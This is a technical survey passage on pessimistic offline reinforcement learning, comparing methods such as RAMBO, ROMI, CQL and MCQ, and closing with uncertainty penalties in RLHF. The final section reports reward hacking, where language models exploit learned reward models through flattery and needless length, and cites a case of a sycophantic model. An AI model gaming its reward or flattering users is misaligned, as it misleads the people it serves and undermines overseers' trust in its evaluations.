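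In the penalty sweep, the best single weight averaged 80.4 on D4RL locomotion. Choosing the best of the five weights separately for each dataset would raise this to 86.8, more than any method in the comparison achieved. Part of that gain is maximisation bias, since the scores are noisy. But hopper-medium alone gained over 50 points from the right weight, and nothing in its dataset indicates that the weight should be 0.2.

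Ni and colleagues divide U by its average, which makes λ more comparable between datasets, but λ still has to be tuned. Its best value was 0.04 for hopper-random, 0.2 for hopper-medium and 1 for a task where a robotic hand turns a pen. MOReL's threshold is no easier to set. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that MOReL's code calculates and tunes the threshold differently from the MOReL paper, whose appendix does not list it among the settings.

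The return in imagination is a poor guide for choosing λ, because it looks best when λ is too low. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the policies that crashed had earned high imagined rewards. A penalty that is too high is easier to spot. A robot that stands still stays where the model is accurate, so it should also stand still in its imagined rollouts, and a designer can see this without running the real robot. But the designer can't tell from the rollouts whether a bolder policy would have worked.

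A good value of λ may also stop working when the model changes. Sims and colleagues warn that penalised methods depend on model quality in an unintended way. Better models disagree less, so the same λ produces a smaller penalty, and the overestimation it was suppressing can return. An engineer who retrains the model on more data may have to tune λ again.

Ni and colleagues suggest, as future work, testing candidate policies inside the learned ensemble, with each model weighted by how probable it is given the data. This would need no real trials, and it would count against a policy that does well in only a few of the models. But if every model is wrong about the same unrecorded movement, the test will be wrong about it too.

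## RAMBO and the cost of training a model to be hostile

MOPO lowers the reward for uncertain steps but does not change the learned model's predictions of the next state. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) changes the predictions instead. Its method, RAMBO, keeps training the model while the agent learns, until the model predicts bad outcomes for actions that the data do not cover. This approach, called adversarial model learning, needs no estimate of uncertainty, which is an advantage because neural networks often misjudge how uncertain they are.

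### How the model becomes the adversary

RAMBO treats offline learning as a game between the policy and the model:

maximise over π: min over T in 𝓜 of V(π, T)

V(π, T) is the value of policy π in model T, and 𝓜 is an uncertainty set of models close to the one that fits the data best. A model is in 𝓜 if the squared total variation distance between its predictions and those of the best fit, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is at most ξ. Models in 𝓜 can predict anything for unrecorded actions.

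Finding the worst model exactly is impractical, so the two sides take turns. The agent trains for 1,000 updates on a mixture of recorded steps and short rollouts. The model then trains for 1,000 updates to reduce the loss

λ · V(π, T) − average log-probability of the recorded transitions

and the cycle repeats 2,000 times. The second term keeps the model accurate on the data, while the first lowers the value of the current policy. The radius ξ no longer appears. In theory, the balance between the two terms should adjust during training to keep the model inside the set, but RAMBO fixes it by hand through λ.

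This adversarial weight is different from a penalty weight, although papers use the same letter, λ, for both. In MOPO, doubling λ doubles the penalty subtracted from every reward. In RAMBO, λ sets how much lowering the value counts relative to fitting the data, and no simple formula gives the resulting drop in value.

In an invented example, the model predicts the next state as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each extra unit of the next state adds 10 to the value. For a well-recorded action, the term that lowers the value and the term that fits the data balance when the predicted mean is 10λ below the true one. This shift is 0.003 at λ = 0.0003 and 1 at λ = 0.1, where it lowers the value by 10. For an action with no records, nothing opposes the value-lowering term, so every update lowers the prediction further, and λ only sets how fast it falls. In a real network, the data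 still limit this fall somewhat, because the same parameters produce the predictions for recorded and unrecorded actions.

Rigter and colleagues demonstrated the intended effect on a problem where the state and the action are each a single number. Actions can range from −1 to 1, but the data cover only −0.3 to 0.3, and the best action in that range is 0.3. An ordinary model extrapolated that an action near 1 would be better, so the agent chose it. After 15 rounds of RAMBO with λ = 0.03, the model still fitted the data but predicted poor outcomes for actions outside −0.3 to 0.3, so the agent chose about 0.3.

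RAMBO introduces its pessimism gradually, which can help the agent find the best recorded action. In another test, the recorded actions formed four separate clusters, the best of which had an average reward of 1.5. COMBO, a method that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions from the start, produced very low estimates between the clusters, and the agent could get stuck at a worse cluster. Over 20 runs, RAMBO's average reward was 1.49 and COMBO's was 1.41.

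### What the adversary added

On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 57.9 without the adversarial updates and 64.4 for MOReL, the best earlier method in the comparison. The effect of the updates varied greatly between robots. With five-step rollouts, raising λ from 0 to 0.0003 lifted the hopper's score from 47.5 to 92.8 on the medium dataset and from 36.7 to 93.5 on medium-replay. The same change lowered the walker's score on medium-replay from 85.0 to 62.1.

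Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of rollout length and λ on each dataset and reported the best one. On 4 of the 12 datasets, the best combination had λ = 0, which means no adversary.

### Turning up the adversarial weight

In the appendix to *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter and colleagues warn that setting λ too high can make training unstable and Q-values extremely negative. In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how small a λ is enough to cause these problems by running RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with λ set to 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1.

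On the half-cheetah's medium-expert dataset, the three smallest weights gave nearly the same Q-values. At 0.05 and 0.1, the Q-values ran off to very negative numbers. At 0.1 the gradient of the adversarial term also exploded, and the Q-values dropped sharply. The other datasets followed the same pattern:

| Adversarial weight | Q-values and scores | Datasets with exploding gradients |
|---|---|---|
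| 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 | Almost no difference between the weights | None reported |
| 0.05 | Q-values diverge, scores collapse | 2 of 9 (both hopper) |
| 0.1 | Q-values diverge, scores collapse | 7 of 9 |

Qiao and colleagues give two reasons. A fixed λ is a poor substitute for a limit on how far the model deviates, and the adversarial updates pull the model towards regions where the value drops steeply.

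Their finding that tiny weights hardly matter conflicts with the original results, where a weight of 0.0003 roughly doubled the hopper's scores. They used a different implementation and trained for 1 million steps in their benchmark runs, half as many as Rigter and colleagues. If the adversary's effect builds up with every update, shorter training would make a small weight look weaker, but neither paper tests this.

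### Telling a timid policy from failed training

Qiao and colleagues describe RAMBO as both overly conservative and unstable. Excessive caution and training divergence are different failures with different remedies.

The exploding gradients at 0.1 are clearly divergence. The result at 0.05 is harder to classify, because Q-values kept falling on datasets where gradients did not explode. Excessive pessimism probably started the fall, since the loss puts no lower limit on the values of unrecorded actions. But values that keep falling no longer measure caution. Subtracting a million from every Q-value would not change the agent's choices, because the policy depends only on the differences between actions.

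The sweep therefore shows that RAMBO is hard to set to a moderate level of caution. It does not establish whether RAMBO produces robots that stand still, because Qiao and colleagues report scores but not movements. They also tested no weight between 0.005 and 0.05, where a stable but timid policy would most likely appear.

A practitioner can separate the two failures with a few checks:

| Check | Timid policy | Training divergence |
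|---|---|---|
| Q-values over time | Settle at a low level | Keep falling, or swing widely |
| Q-values against returns in the frozen model | Roughly agree | Differ enormously |
| Gradients | Small and steady | Grow suddenly |
| Behaviour | Similar in every run, such as standing still | Erratic, and different between runs |
| Same caution setting, lower learning rates | Policy stays timid | Training often recovers |

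The first check compares Q-values with the lowest value the rewards allow. If no reward is below −1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value below −100, so a Q-value of −50,000 would be a numerical failure. RAMBO also needs the second check, because its model predicts rewards too and the adversary can push these below their real range. In this check, the practitioner stops training the model, lets the policy act in it and adds up the imagined rewards. If the total matches the low Q-values, the agent has correctly solved a problem that is too pessimistic.

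Runs with no adversary (λ = 0) show that Q-values can diverge without pessimism. *RAMBO-RL* measures the instability of each setting by adding the average Q-value at the end of training to its variance over the last 100 rounds. For the walker on medium-expert data with five-step rollouts, it was 6.9 billion at λ = 0 and 20 million at λ = 0.0003. With two-step rollouts and λ = 0.0003, it was 372. The edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues describe could be the cause at λ = 0, since these rollouts are short and nothing keeps the Q-values low.

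Poorly chosen learning rates can also be enough to ruin a run. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rates of a related method on hopper data. The score fell to about 3.3 when the policy learned as fast as the model. An overly cautious policy could get a similar score, but lowering the policy's learning rate restored good performance.

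Rigter and colleagues also used their measure to choose settings without running the robot, taking the combination with the lowest total. This worked fairly well, averaging 65.5 against 68.9 when they chose by real returns. However, the rule favours low Q-values, so it would select a stable but overly cautious policy over a less cautious one that performs well. The rule was safe here partly because λ was tiny or zero in all three candidates.

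### ROMI: a target instead of a push

Qiao and colleagues propose a replacement called ROMI, in which the model has a definite target for how bad its predictions should be. It starts from an uncertainty set based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They then replace the search over models with a search over nearby states:

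worst expected value in the set = average over next states s′ of [ min of V(ŝ) over all ŝ within distance ξ of s′ ]

For each recorded transition, ROMI draws 10 random states within distance ξ of the recorded next state s′ and finds the lowest value among them. The loss is the squared difference between this value and the value of the state the model predicts.

Suppose again that each unit of the next state is worth 10, and that the recorded next state has a value of 30. The target is 29 with ξ = 0.1 and 20 with ξ = 1. Once the model's prediction has that value, the loss is zero and training stops pushing the value lower, whereas RAMBO has no such limit for unrecorded actions.

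In general, the equation holds only if no next state moves farther than ξ. The Wasserstein set limits the average movement, so an adversary could leave half the probability in place and move the other half by 2ξ. That adversary can reach a cliff just outside the ball, but ROMI's target doesn't account for it. ROMI may therefore be less cautious than a method that guards against the whole Wasserstein set.

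A model trained only on values could predict a completely wrong state that happens to have the right value. ROMI therefore fits the model to the recorded transitions in the usual way, but weights each one between 0.5 and 2. A second network learns the weights that bring the predicted values closest to their targets. On the two datasets where Qiao and colleagues removed this weighting and trained on the value loss directly, prediction errors rose and scores fell. The weighting probably also contributes to ROMI's stability, since the model trains only on real transitions.

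Qiao and colleagues prove that the learned Q-value stays within these limits:

true Q − γ(ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − γ) ≤ learned Q ≤ true Q + γε₁/(1 − γ)

Here ε₁ is the largest amount by which the model misses its target value during rollouts. ε₂ is the largest gap between the true expected value of the next state and the lowest value in the ball, and it grows with ξ. With γ = 0.99, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.5, the learned value can be at most 59.4 too low or 9.9 too high. These limits are wide, but they rule out the learned value falling indefinitely as long as ε₁ and ε₂ stay bounded. That depends on the learned value function not becoming too steep, so the proof excludes by assumption one way training can diverge.

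The experiments support the claim of stability. Qiao and colleagues varied ξ from 0.01 to 10 on two medium-expert datasets, half-cheetah and walker, and neither gradients nor Q-values diverged at any setting. On the half-cheetah data, a larger ξ clearly lowered Q-values, giving the gradual control that RAMBO lacked.

ROMI also scored higher on all three benchmarks. The table shows average scores per dataset. MOBILE is the penalised method that Sims and colleagues also tested.

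| Benchmark | RAMBO | MOBILE | ROMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 67.0 | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 42.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 15.8 | 28.9 | 31.1 |

Some of ROMI's largest gains came where RAMBO had done badly. On the walker's medium-expert data, the score rose from 73.7 to 113.3. The locomotion comparison is somewhat unfavourable to MOBILE, which ran for 1 million steps instead of the 3 million in its own paper. ROMI takes about a quarter more computing time than RAMBO, and its ξ is fixed once training begins.

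### Other ways to bound the adversary

ROMBRL, the method of Chen, Xu and colleagues, keeps the hostile model but restores the limit that RAMBO dropped. The model's KL divergence from the best fit, averaged over the data, should be at most ε. During training, a multiplier on this constraint grows when the divergence exceeds ε, which pulls the model back towards the data, and shrinks when the divergence is well below ε. The policy's updates also account for how the model and the multiplier will respond. On one walker dataset, accounting for the model's response with a fixed multiplier helped only slightly, while including the multiplier's response helped a great deal.

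Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested whether policies trained against a hostile model cope with a changed environment. They added random noise to each change in the robot's state, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that change. Over nine datasets, RAMBO's average score fell from 82.7 to 66.0 and MOBILE's from 95.9 to 85.3, while ROMBRL's barely changed, from 92.8 to 93.4. ROMBRL was therefore about 3 points behind MOBILE without the noise but 8 points ahead with it. In a simulated fusion reactor, where the agent must keep the plasma close to a target, ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47 and RAMBO's was 168.

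*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a hostile model. Its method, RRPI, trains an ordinary ensemble once and leaves it unchanged. Each time it updates a Q-value, it uses the ensemble member that gives the lowest result. This lowers the Q-value only slightly where the members agree. A separate setting, α, keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

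RRPI can still combine the worst member at one step with a different worst member at the next, as in rectangular planning, but no prediction can be worse than that of the most pessimistic member. This bounded pessimism improved performance on the tasks Lin and colleagues tested. When they used a randomly chosen member instead, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by between 1% and 72%.

All four methods have scores on the same nine D4RL datasets, which exclude the random and expert-only data:

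| Method | What sets the caution | What limits it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Adversarial weight λ | Fit to the recorded transitions | 83.7 |
| ROMBRL | KL radius ε | A multiplier that adjusts during training | 92.8 |
| ROMI | Radius ξ of the ball | A target value for each transition | 95.7 |
| RRPI | Disagreement within the ensemble | The most pessimistic member | 99.2 |

The scores come from four papers, so small differences mean little, and the amount of tuning also differed. Chen, Xu and colleagues used ε = 10 throughout, although their tests suggest stronger noise needs a larger radius. Qiao and colleagues chose the best of four values of ξ for each dataset by its performance in the real environment. The best ξ was 0.01 on every D4RL walker dataset and 1 on three of the four hopper datasets, so ξ is as hard to choose offline as a penalty weight.

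## Conservative Q-learning and the pull towards the data

RAMBO, ROMI and the penalised methods all make a learned model of the environment more pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no such model because it directly lowers the Q-values of actions that are not in the dataset. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which has since become a standard baseline.

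### The loss

The most common version of CQL minimises the following loss, averaged over the recorded states:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q-value of the recorded actions ] + ½ · ( Q(s,a) − target )²

The sum runs over all possible actions in the state. The squared error applies only to recorded actions, and the target is the usual one from the Bellman equation. Each part has its own effect:

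- The logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth quantity close to the highest Q-value in the state. Minimising it lowers all Q-values, and the highest ones most.
- The average has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises the Q-values of recorded actions.
- The squared error keeps the Q-values of recorded actions close to what the recorded rewards support.

The weight α sets the strength of the first two effects. For a recorded action, all three effects balance. For an unrecorded action, only the soft maximum applies, so if the agent stored its Q-values in a table, that action's value would keep falling throughout training. In a neural network, the fall is slower because the unrecorded action shares parameters with recorded ones.

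Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value. This bound applies to the average of the Q-values over the policy's actions, so single Q-values can still be too high. A simpler loss without the raising term keeps every Q-value below its true value, but its estimates are lower than they need to be. The proof requires a smaller α as the dataset grows.

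### A better action just outside the data

In an invented example, a delivery robot makes one decision, its speed. Every record is at 1.0 m/s, which is worth 5. Nobody has tried 1.1 m/s, which is worth 8. The Q-network's first guess for it is 7. Suppose the loss also includes 0.05 · (Q − 7)² for the faster speed, to imitate the way shared parameters hold an unrecorded action near its first guess. Minimising the total gives these values:

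| α | Q-value at 1.0 m/s | Q-value at 1.1 m/s | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 1.1 m/s |
| 0.1 | 5.08 | 6.24 | 1.1 m/s |
| 1 | 5.27 | 4.28 | 1.0 m/s |
| 5 | 5.40 | 2.97 | 1.0 m/s |

The choice switches at an α of about 0.36. The true value of the untried action does not affect this threshold, just as it did not affect the break-even weight in the bandit. CQL also widens the gap between the two estimates, because it raises the estimate for the recorded speed above its true value of 5 and lowers the estimate for the other speed. Kumar and colleagues call this property "gap-expanding".

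*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a similar case, in which an owner can keep or replace an engine that has either low or high mileage. The log has 40 records of each choice at low mileage and 40 of keeping the engine at high mileage, but none of replacing it at high mileage, which is the best choice there. At high mileage, the true value of replacing the engine is 4.31, against 4.08 for keeping it. CQL valued replacing it at −2.78 and keeping it at 2.00.

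Removing the penalty did not help here. Fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the Bellman update on the dataset with no pessimism, valued the missing choice at 0 and also kept the engine. The values that CQL and fitted Q-iteration gave the missing choice both come from a tiny extra term that pulls all values towards 0. Without that term, the CQL value would have no lower limit.

### How strong the pull is

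CQL never compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones directly, yet its effect is close to a penalty for differing from them. Kumar and colleagues showed this for a version of the loss that lowers the average Q-value under the learned policy instead of the soft maximum. The resulting policy π maximises its return in an environment estimated from the data, minus a penalty at each step of

α · [ Σ π(a|s)² / β(a|s) − 1 ]

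where β(a|s) is the share of the records in state s that used action a. If π copies β exactly, the penalty is zero. If it always takes an action that makes up 1% of the records, the penalty is 99α.

For a single decision between two actions, this formula has a simple solution. If one action pays g more than the other and makes up a share β of the data, the agent will choose it with probability

β + g · β(1 − β) / (2α)

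up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for g = 1.

| Share of the better action in the data | Chosen at α = 1 | Chosen at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 55% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every row except the last, the agent has learned that the action yields 1 more reward, but it still rarely takes the action if the people who made the records rarely took it. The formula also does not include the number of records, so a million records give the same policy as a thousand with the same shares. The VI-LCB penalty, by contrast, shrinks as the count of an action grows. A CQL user who collects more data has to lower α to benefit fully from it.

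This pull was very useful on the benchmarks of 2020. On D4RL data that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5 with the hopper and 91.1 with the walker, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 11.1 and 2.7 respectively. Those methods included plain imitation, which copies the bad behaviour along with the good. In the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, CQL reached the goal in 54% to 61% of attempts, while no other method exceeded 8%. Its advantage was much smaller on data from a single policy, and an earlier method scored slightly higher on the walker's medium dataset.

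### Milder treatment of unseen actions

An unseen action has to rank below the best recorded one if the agent is to avoid it, but it does not have to rank far below. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build their method, MCQ, on this observation. In its ideal form, MCQ gives every unseen action the value

highest Q-value of any recorded action in the state − δ

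where δ is a small positive number. With δ = 0.01, the untried speed in the robot example gets a value of 4.99, against 2.97 under CQL with α = 5.

The robot still drives at 1.0 m/s, but the shape of the value estimates around the data changes. Lyu and colleagues argue that a sharp drop at the edge of the data makes it harder for a network to generalise between recorded actions, and therefore harder to combine good parts of mediocre episodes. A small gap is also easier to reverse if the robot later gets to try the faster speed. They report that MCQ did better than earlier methods on most D4RL locomotion tasks, especially with non-expert data, and clearly better when the agent kept learning online.

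With many states and continuous actions, nobody can list the recorded actions in each state. MCQ therefore trains a second network to imitate the recorded behaviour, draws N actions from it, and uses their highest Q-value as the target for actions that the current policy proposes. Some of these proposed actions may be in the data, but this does little harm because the ordinary Bellman error still trains recorded actions towards their proper values.

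The imitating network can itself produce unseen actions with inflated values. If its probabilities differ from the recorded ones by at most ε in total variation distance, the expected target is too high by at most

( 1 − (1 − 2ε)^N ) · r_max / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, this is 2 for N = 1 and about 18 for N = 10, where the largest possible value is 100. A smaller N is therefore more cautious. Lyu and colleagues proved that, in the ideal form, the learned policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour. But even a terrible unseen action gets a value just below that of the best recorded action. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will avoid it, but one that chooses partly at random may not.

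A bootstrapped penalty treats near and distant actions differently. The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeats an estimate on random resamples of the data. The agent trains several Q-functions on such resamples, or from different random starting weights, and uses

average Q(s,a) − κ · standard deviation of the Q-functions

in place of a single estimate. This applies the idea of an ensemble penalty to values instead of imagined rewards, so the penalty again shrinks near the data.

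Suppose three Q-functions each give the recorded speed, 1.0 m/s, a value of 5. For 1.1 m/s they give 6.6, 7.0 and 7.4, and for 2.0 m/s they give 1, 7 and 13. The average value is 7 for both untried speeds, but the standard deviations are 0.33 and 4.9. With κ = 2, the penalised values are 6.3 and −2.8, so the robot tries 1.1 m/s and avoids 2.0 m/s. It would stay at 1.0 m/s only if κ were above about 6.

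This works only if the Q-functions disagree where they are wrong, and they may all make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that penalties based on uncertainty estimates had generally not worked well offline, because the estimates have to be very accurate. In their own test, taking the lowest value from an ensemble tended to overestimate the policy's return, whereas CQL underestimated it on all three tasks.

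### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism ties an agent to its data, the rewards may matter less than expected. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2023), Li, Misra and colleagues tested this by replacing the recorded rewards with three kinds of wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

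The table shows scores under the true reward for CQL and ATAC, a method that trains its policy against a deliberately pessimistic value estimate. The second column gives the average score of the recorded behaviour.

| Dataset and method | Data | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 44.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
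| Walker medium, ATAC | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker medium, CQL | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert, ATAC | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert, CQL | 64.4 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

On the hopper data, ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the right one, and twice as high as the behaviour it learned from. Imitation scored only 53.3, so it cannot explain the result.

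Li and colleagues attribute this result to the agent's effort to stay within the data. A recorded hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes are the ones in which it hopped well. A pessimistic agent expects the worst outside the data, and it can stay inside for 1,000 steps only if it keeps hopping. Recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, compared with 999.7 for ATAC trained with a reward of zero.

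This works only if the agent cannot stay within the data by falling over, so Li and colleagues removed the falls from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards. A penalised agent on FrozenLake can similarly escape further penalties by stepping into a hole.

The removal also explains CQL's poor results with the walker. When CQL trained on the true reward with the falls removed, it scored 2.1 on the medium dataset, about as bad as with the wrong rewards. ATAC still scored 86.4 under the same conditions. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's training became unstable without the signal that an episode had ended, so these scores are weak evidence of how cautious CQL is.

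Their theorem names the conditions for good behaviour under a wrong reward:

- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The data include everything the best policy would do.
- The data have a "positive bias", which means that policies that stay within the data and do well under the wrong reward also do well under the true one.

They proved that several methods can meet the first condition, including ATAC, VI-LCB, MOPO and MOReL, but not CQL. The half-cheetah's data fail the third condition because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. For the half-cheetah, staying within the data means little more than imitating them, and ATAC's score roughly halved.

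The experiments also used the true reward to choose the level of pessimism. For each dataset and wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four levels and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. A designer who had only the wrong reward could not do this.

### When the data override the reward

Pessimism can protect people from a badly specified reward. Li and colleagues also removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated robots and trained ATAC on the rest, with no other safety measure. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised safety method for each task stayed within it on 7, although it often earned more reward. ATAC went far over the limit on the four tasks where the robot must move in a circle.

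The same mechanism can override a correct reward. If an agent behaves the same way whatever reward it receives, correcting the reward will not change its behaviour. Pessimism can also override only part of a reward, as one of the hopper results shows. PSPI, a method related to ATAC, learned from the medium-replay data with the reward reversed. The true reward gives 1 point for each step upright and more for moving forward, so the reversed one penalised both. Pessimism overrode the incentive to fall, and the hopper stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every test. Its score was 31.0, against 101.4 with the true reward. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, or roughly 31 on this scale, so it had probably stopped moving forward, as the reversed reward encouraged.

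Li and colleagues warn that an offline agent may also reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily remove them. If the doctors in the data rarely gave some patients a treatment that works, a conservative agent may keep withholding it even if the reward gives those patients' health the correct weight. The formula for CQL's pull gives the same result, since a treatment given in 1% of the records stays rare at α = 1.

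More varied data give the reward more influence. The medium-replay datasets come from many different policies, so an agent can behave in many ways while staying within the data. ATAC's hopper score on medium-replay fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the reversed one, whereas on the medium dataset it rose slightly. Varied data therefore help if the reward is right but are risky if it is wrong. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control in benchmarks. If an algorithm scores well with a reward of zero, its score is not evidence that it can maximise a reward.

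### A pricing test against imitation

When the recorded behaviour is already good, a conservative method should also be compared with plain imitation. Rawat tested the two approaches in a simulated shop that has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods. In each period the shop picks one of ten prices, and demand moves between four levels. The records cover 500 sales seasons under a sensible but slightly random pricing rule. Rawat trained each method 20 times and compared its average return with the best possible one.

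| Method | How it treats unfamiliar prices | Share of the optimal return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the recorded choices | 96.8% |
| CQL | Lowers their Q-values | 92.6% |
| BCQ-D | Excludes prices that are rare in the data | 92.0% |
| IQL | Learns values only from recorded prices | 91.8% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | No pessimism | 24.7% |

The lack of pessimism was disastrous for fitted Q-iteration, although the comparison makes the harm look a little worse than it is. Rawat deliberately used a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, a standard way to stabilise training, in CQL but not in fitted Q-iteration. Adding it to fitted Q-iteration would reduce the overestimation but not remove it.

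The conservative methods scored four or five points below imitation, which Rawat sees as what they give up for protection. But excessive caution alone can't explain this gap. As α grows, CQL's policy moves towards the recorded behaviour, and copying that behaviour earned 96.8%. The conservative methods departed from it in places and sometimes chose worse actions. Rawat gives this explanation for BCQ-D, whose Q-values sometimes favoured a slightly worse price among those it allowed.

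The right α was again hard to guess. Rawat tried values of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 and chose 0.1 because larger values made the agent repeat the recorded price in most states.

Making the records more random did not favour CQL either. Even when 90% of the recorded prices were chosen purely at random, imitation still earned at least 95% of the optimum, because the sensible price remained the most common in each state. CQL and IQL stayed near 92%. BCQ-D fell to 25.6%, since almost no price was rare enough to exclude. The simulation therefore supports some form of protection against unfamiliar actions, but gives no reason to prefer conservative Q-values to imitation when the recorded policy is nearly optimal. The mixed random and expert data of 2020 gave the opposite result.

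### The structure of pessimism

Lyu and colleagues hold that conservatism should be as mild as possible, so that the agent can generalise. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, dispute this for agents that face new situations, arguing that what matters for them is whether the pessimism follows the same pattern as the task.

The test problem is a two-jointed robot arm that has to touch a central point. The arm's shoulder sits on a circle around that point. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then has to touch the point from every other position on the circle. Because the task is the same from all sides, rotating the whole scene does not change the true Q-values.

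Suppose the best movement is worth 1 and another is worth 0.5. If pessimism subtracts 10 from both at every position, the values become −9 and −9.5, and the network still has only one pattern to learn. Now suppose pessimism instead subtracts 0.3 from the best movement at just one position, where records happen to be scarce. The values there become 0.7 and 0.5, so the agent still chooses correctly at all four positions. But the network has learned that the values depend on the angle, and the agent may choose the wrong movement between those positions.

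Weltevrede and colleagues proved two theorems about very wide networks trained on given pessimistic values. The first covers symmetric pessimism, which is the same at all the training positions. If the best action leads by a large enough margin in training, the agent is very likely to act optimally at new positions too, however far the pessimistic values are below the true ones. The second shows that in some problems a much milder but asymmetric pessimism is certain to fail at new positions, even though the agent behaves perfectly in training.

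They then trained ordinary networks on both kinds of values. The amount of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic estimate. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest gap | Symmetric: return at new positions | Asymmetric: return at new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

At a gap of 10, the asymmetric version also failed at the training positions, with a return of 0.51, so poor generalisation only partly explains its last score. The other rows are a cleaner comparison because their training returns were at least 0.98.

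These theorems assume that the best action still has the highest pessimistic value in training. This rules out policy collapse, so the theorems do not show that strong pessimism is harmless. Subtracting 10 from every action's value would not change which action the agent chooses, but CQL lowers the values of some actions and raises others, by amounts that depend on which actions the data contain. Its pessimism is therefore likely to be asymmetric whenever the data cover actions unevenly.

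One remedy is to enforce the symmetry directly. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position and rotated the data by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The usual method is to add the rotated copies to the training data. They preferred to add a consistency loss, which penalises the policy network for giving different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy.

| Data | No rotation | Rotated copies added | Consistency loss |
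|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The consistency loss helped most when the data were poor, and the results for CQL were similar. The loss doesn't change the amount of pessimism. But the designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method only on this arm. Few tasks are exactly symmetric, and a symmetry provides no information about the value of a movement that was never recorded at any angle.

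## Penalties on uncertain rewards in language-model training

The main uncertainty for the walking robots was how they would move, but in language-model training it is the reward. The dynamics are known because each new word is added to the existing text, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and pessimism can steer the language model away from answers where that prediction is unreliable.

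### Training against a learned reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The language model is the policy, and each complete answer counts as one action. Training maximises

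average reward − β · KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is the language model as it was before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it.

The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers. Training pushes the policy towards those answers, and the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. This is called reward hacking. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) mention flattery and needless length as typical results. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* discusses a 2025 case in which an OpenAI model became sycophantic because one reward signal outweighed the others. The new model's offline benchmark results had looked good, and users had preferred it in comparison tests.

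### Subtracting the uncertainty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores of an answer:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score − λ · variance of the scores

The variance formula is an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's, applied once per answer.

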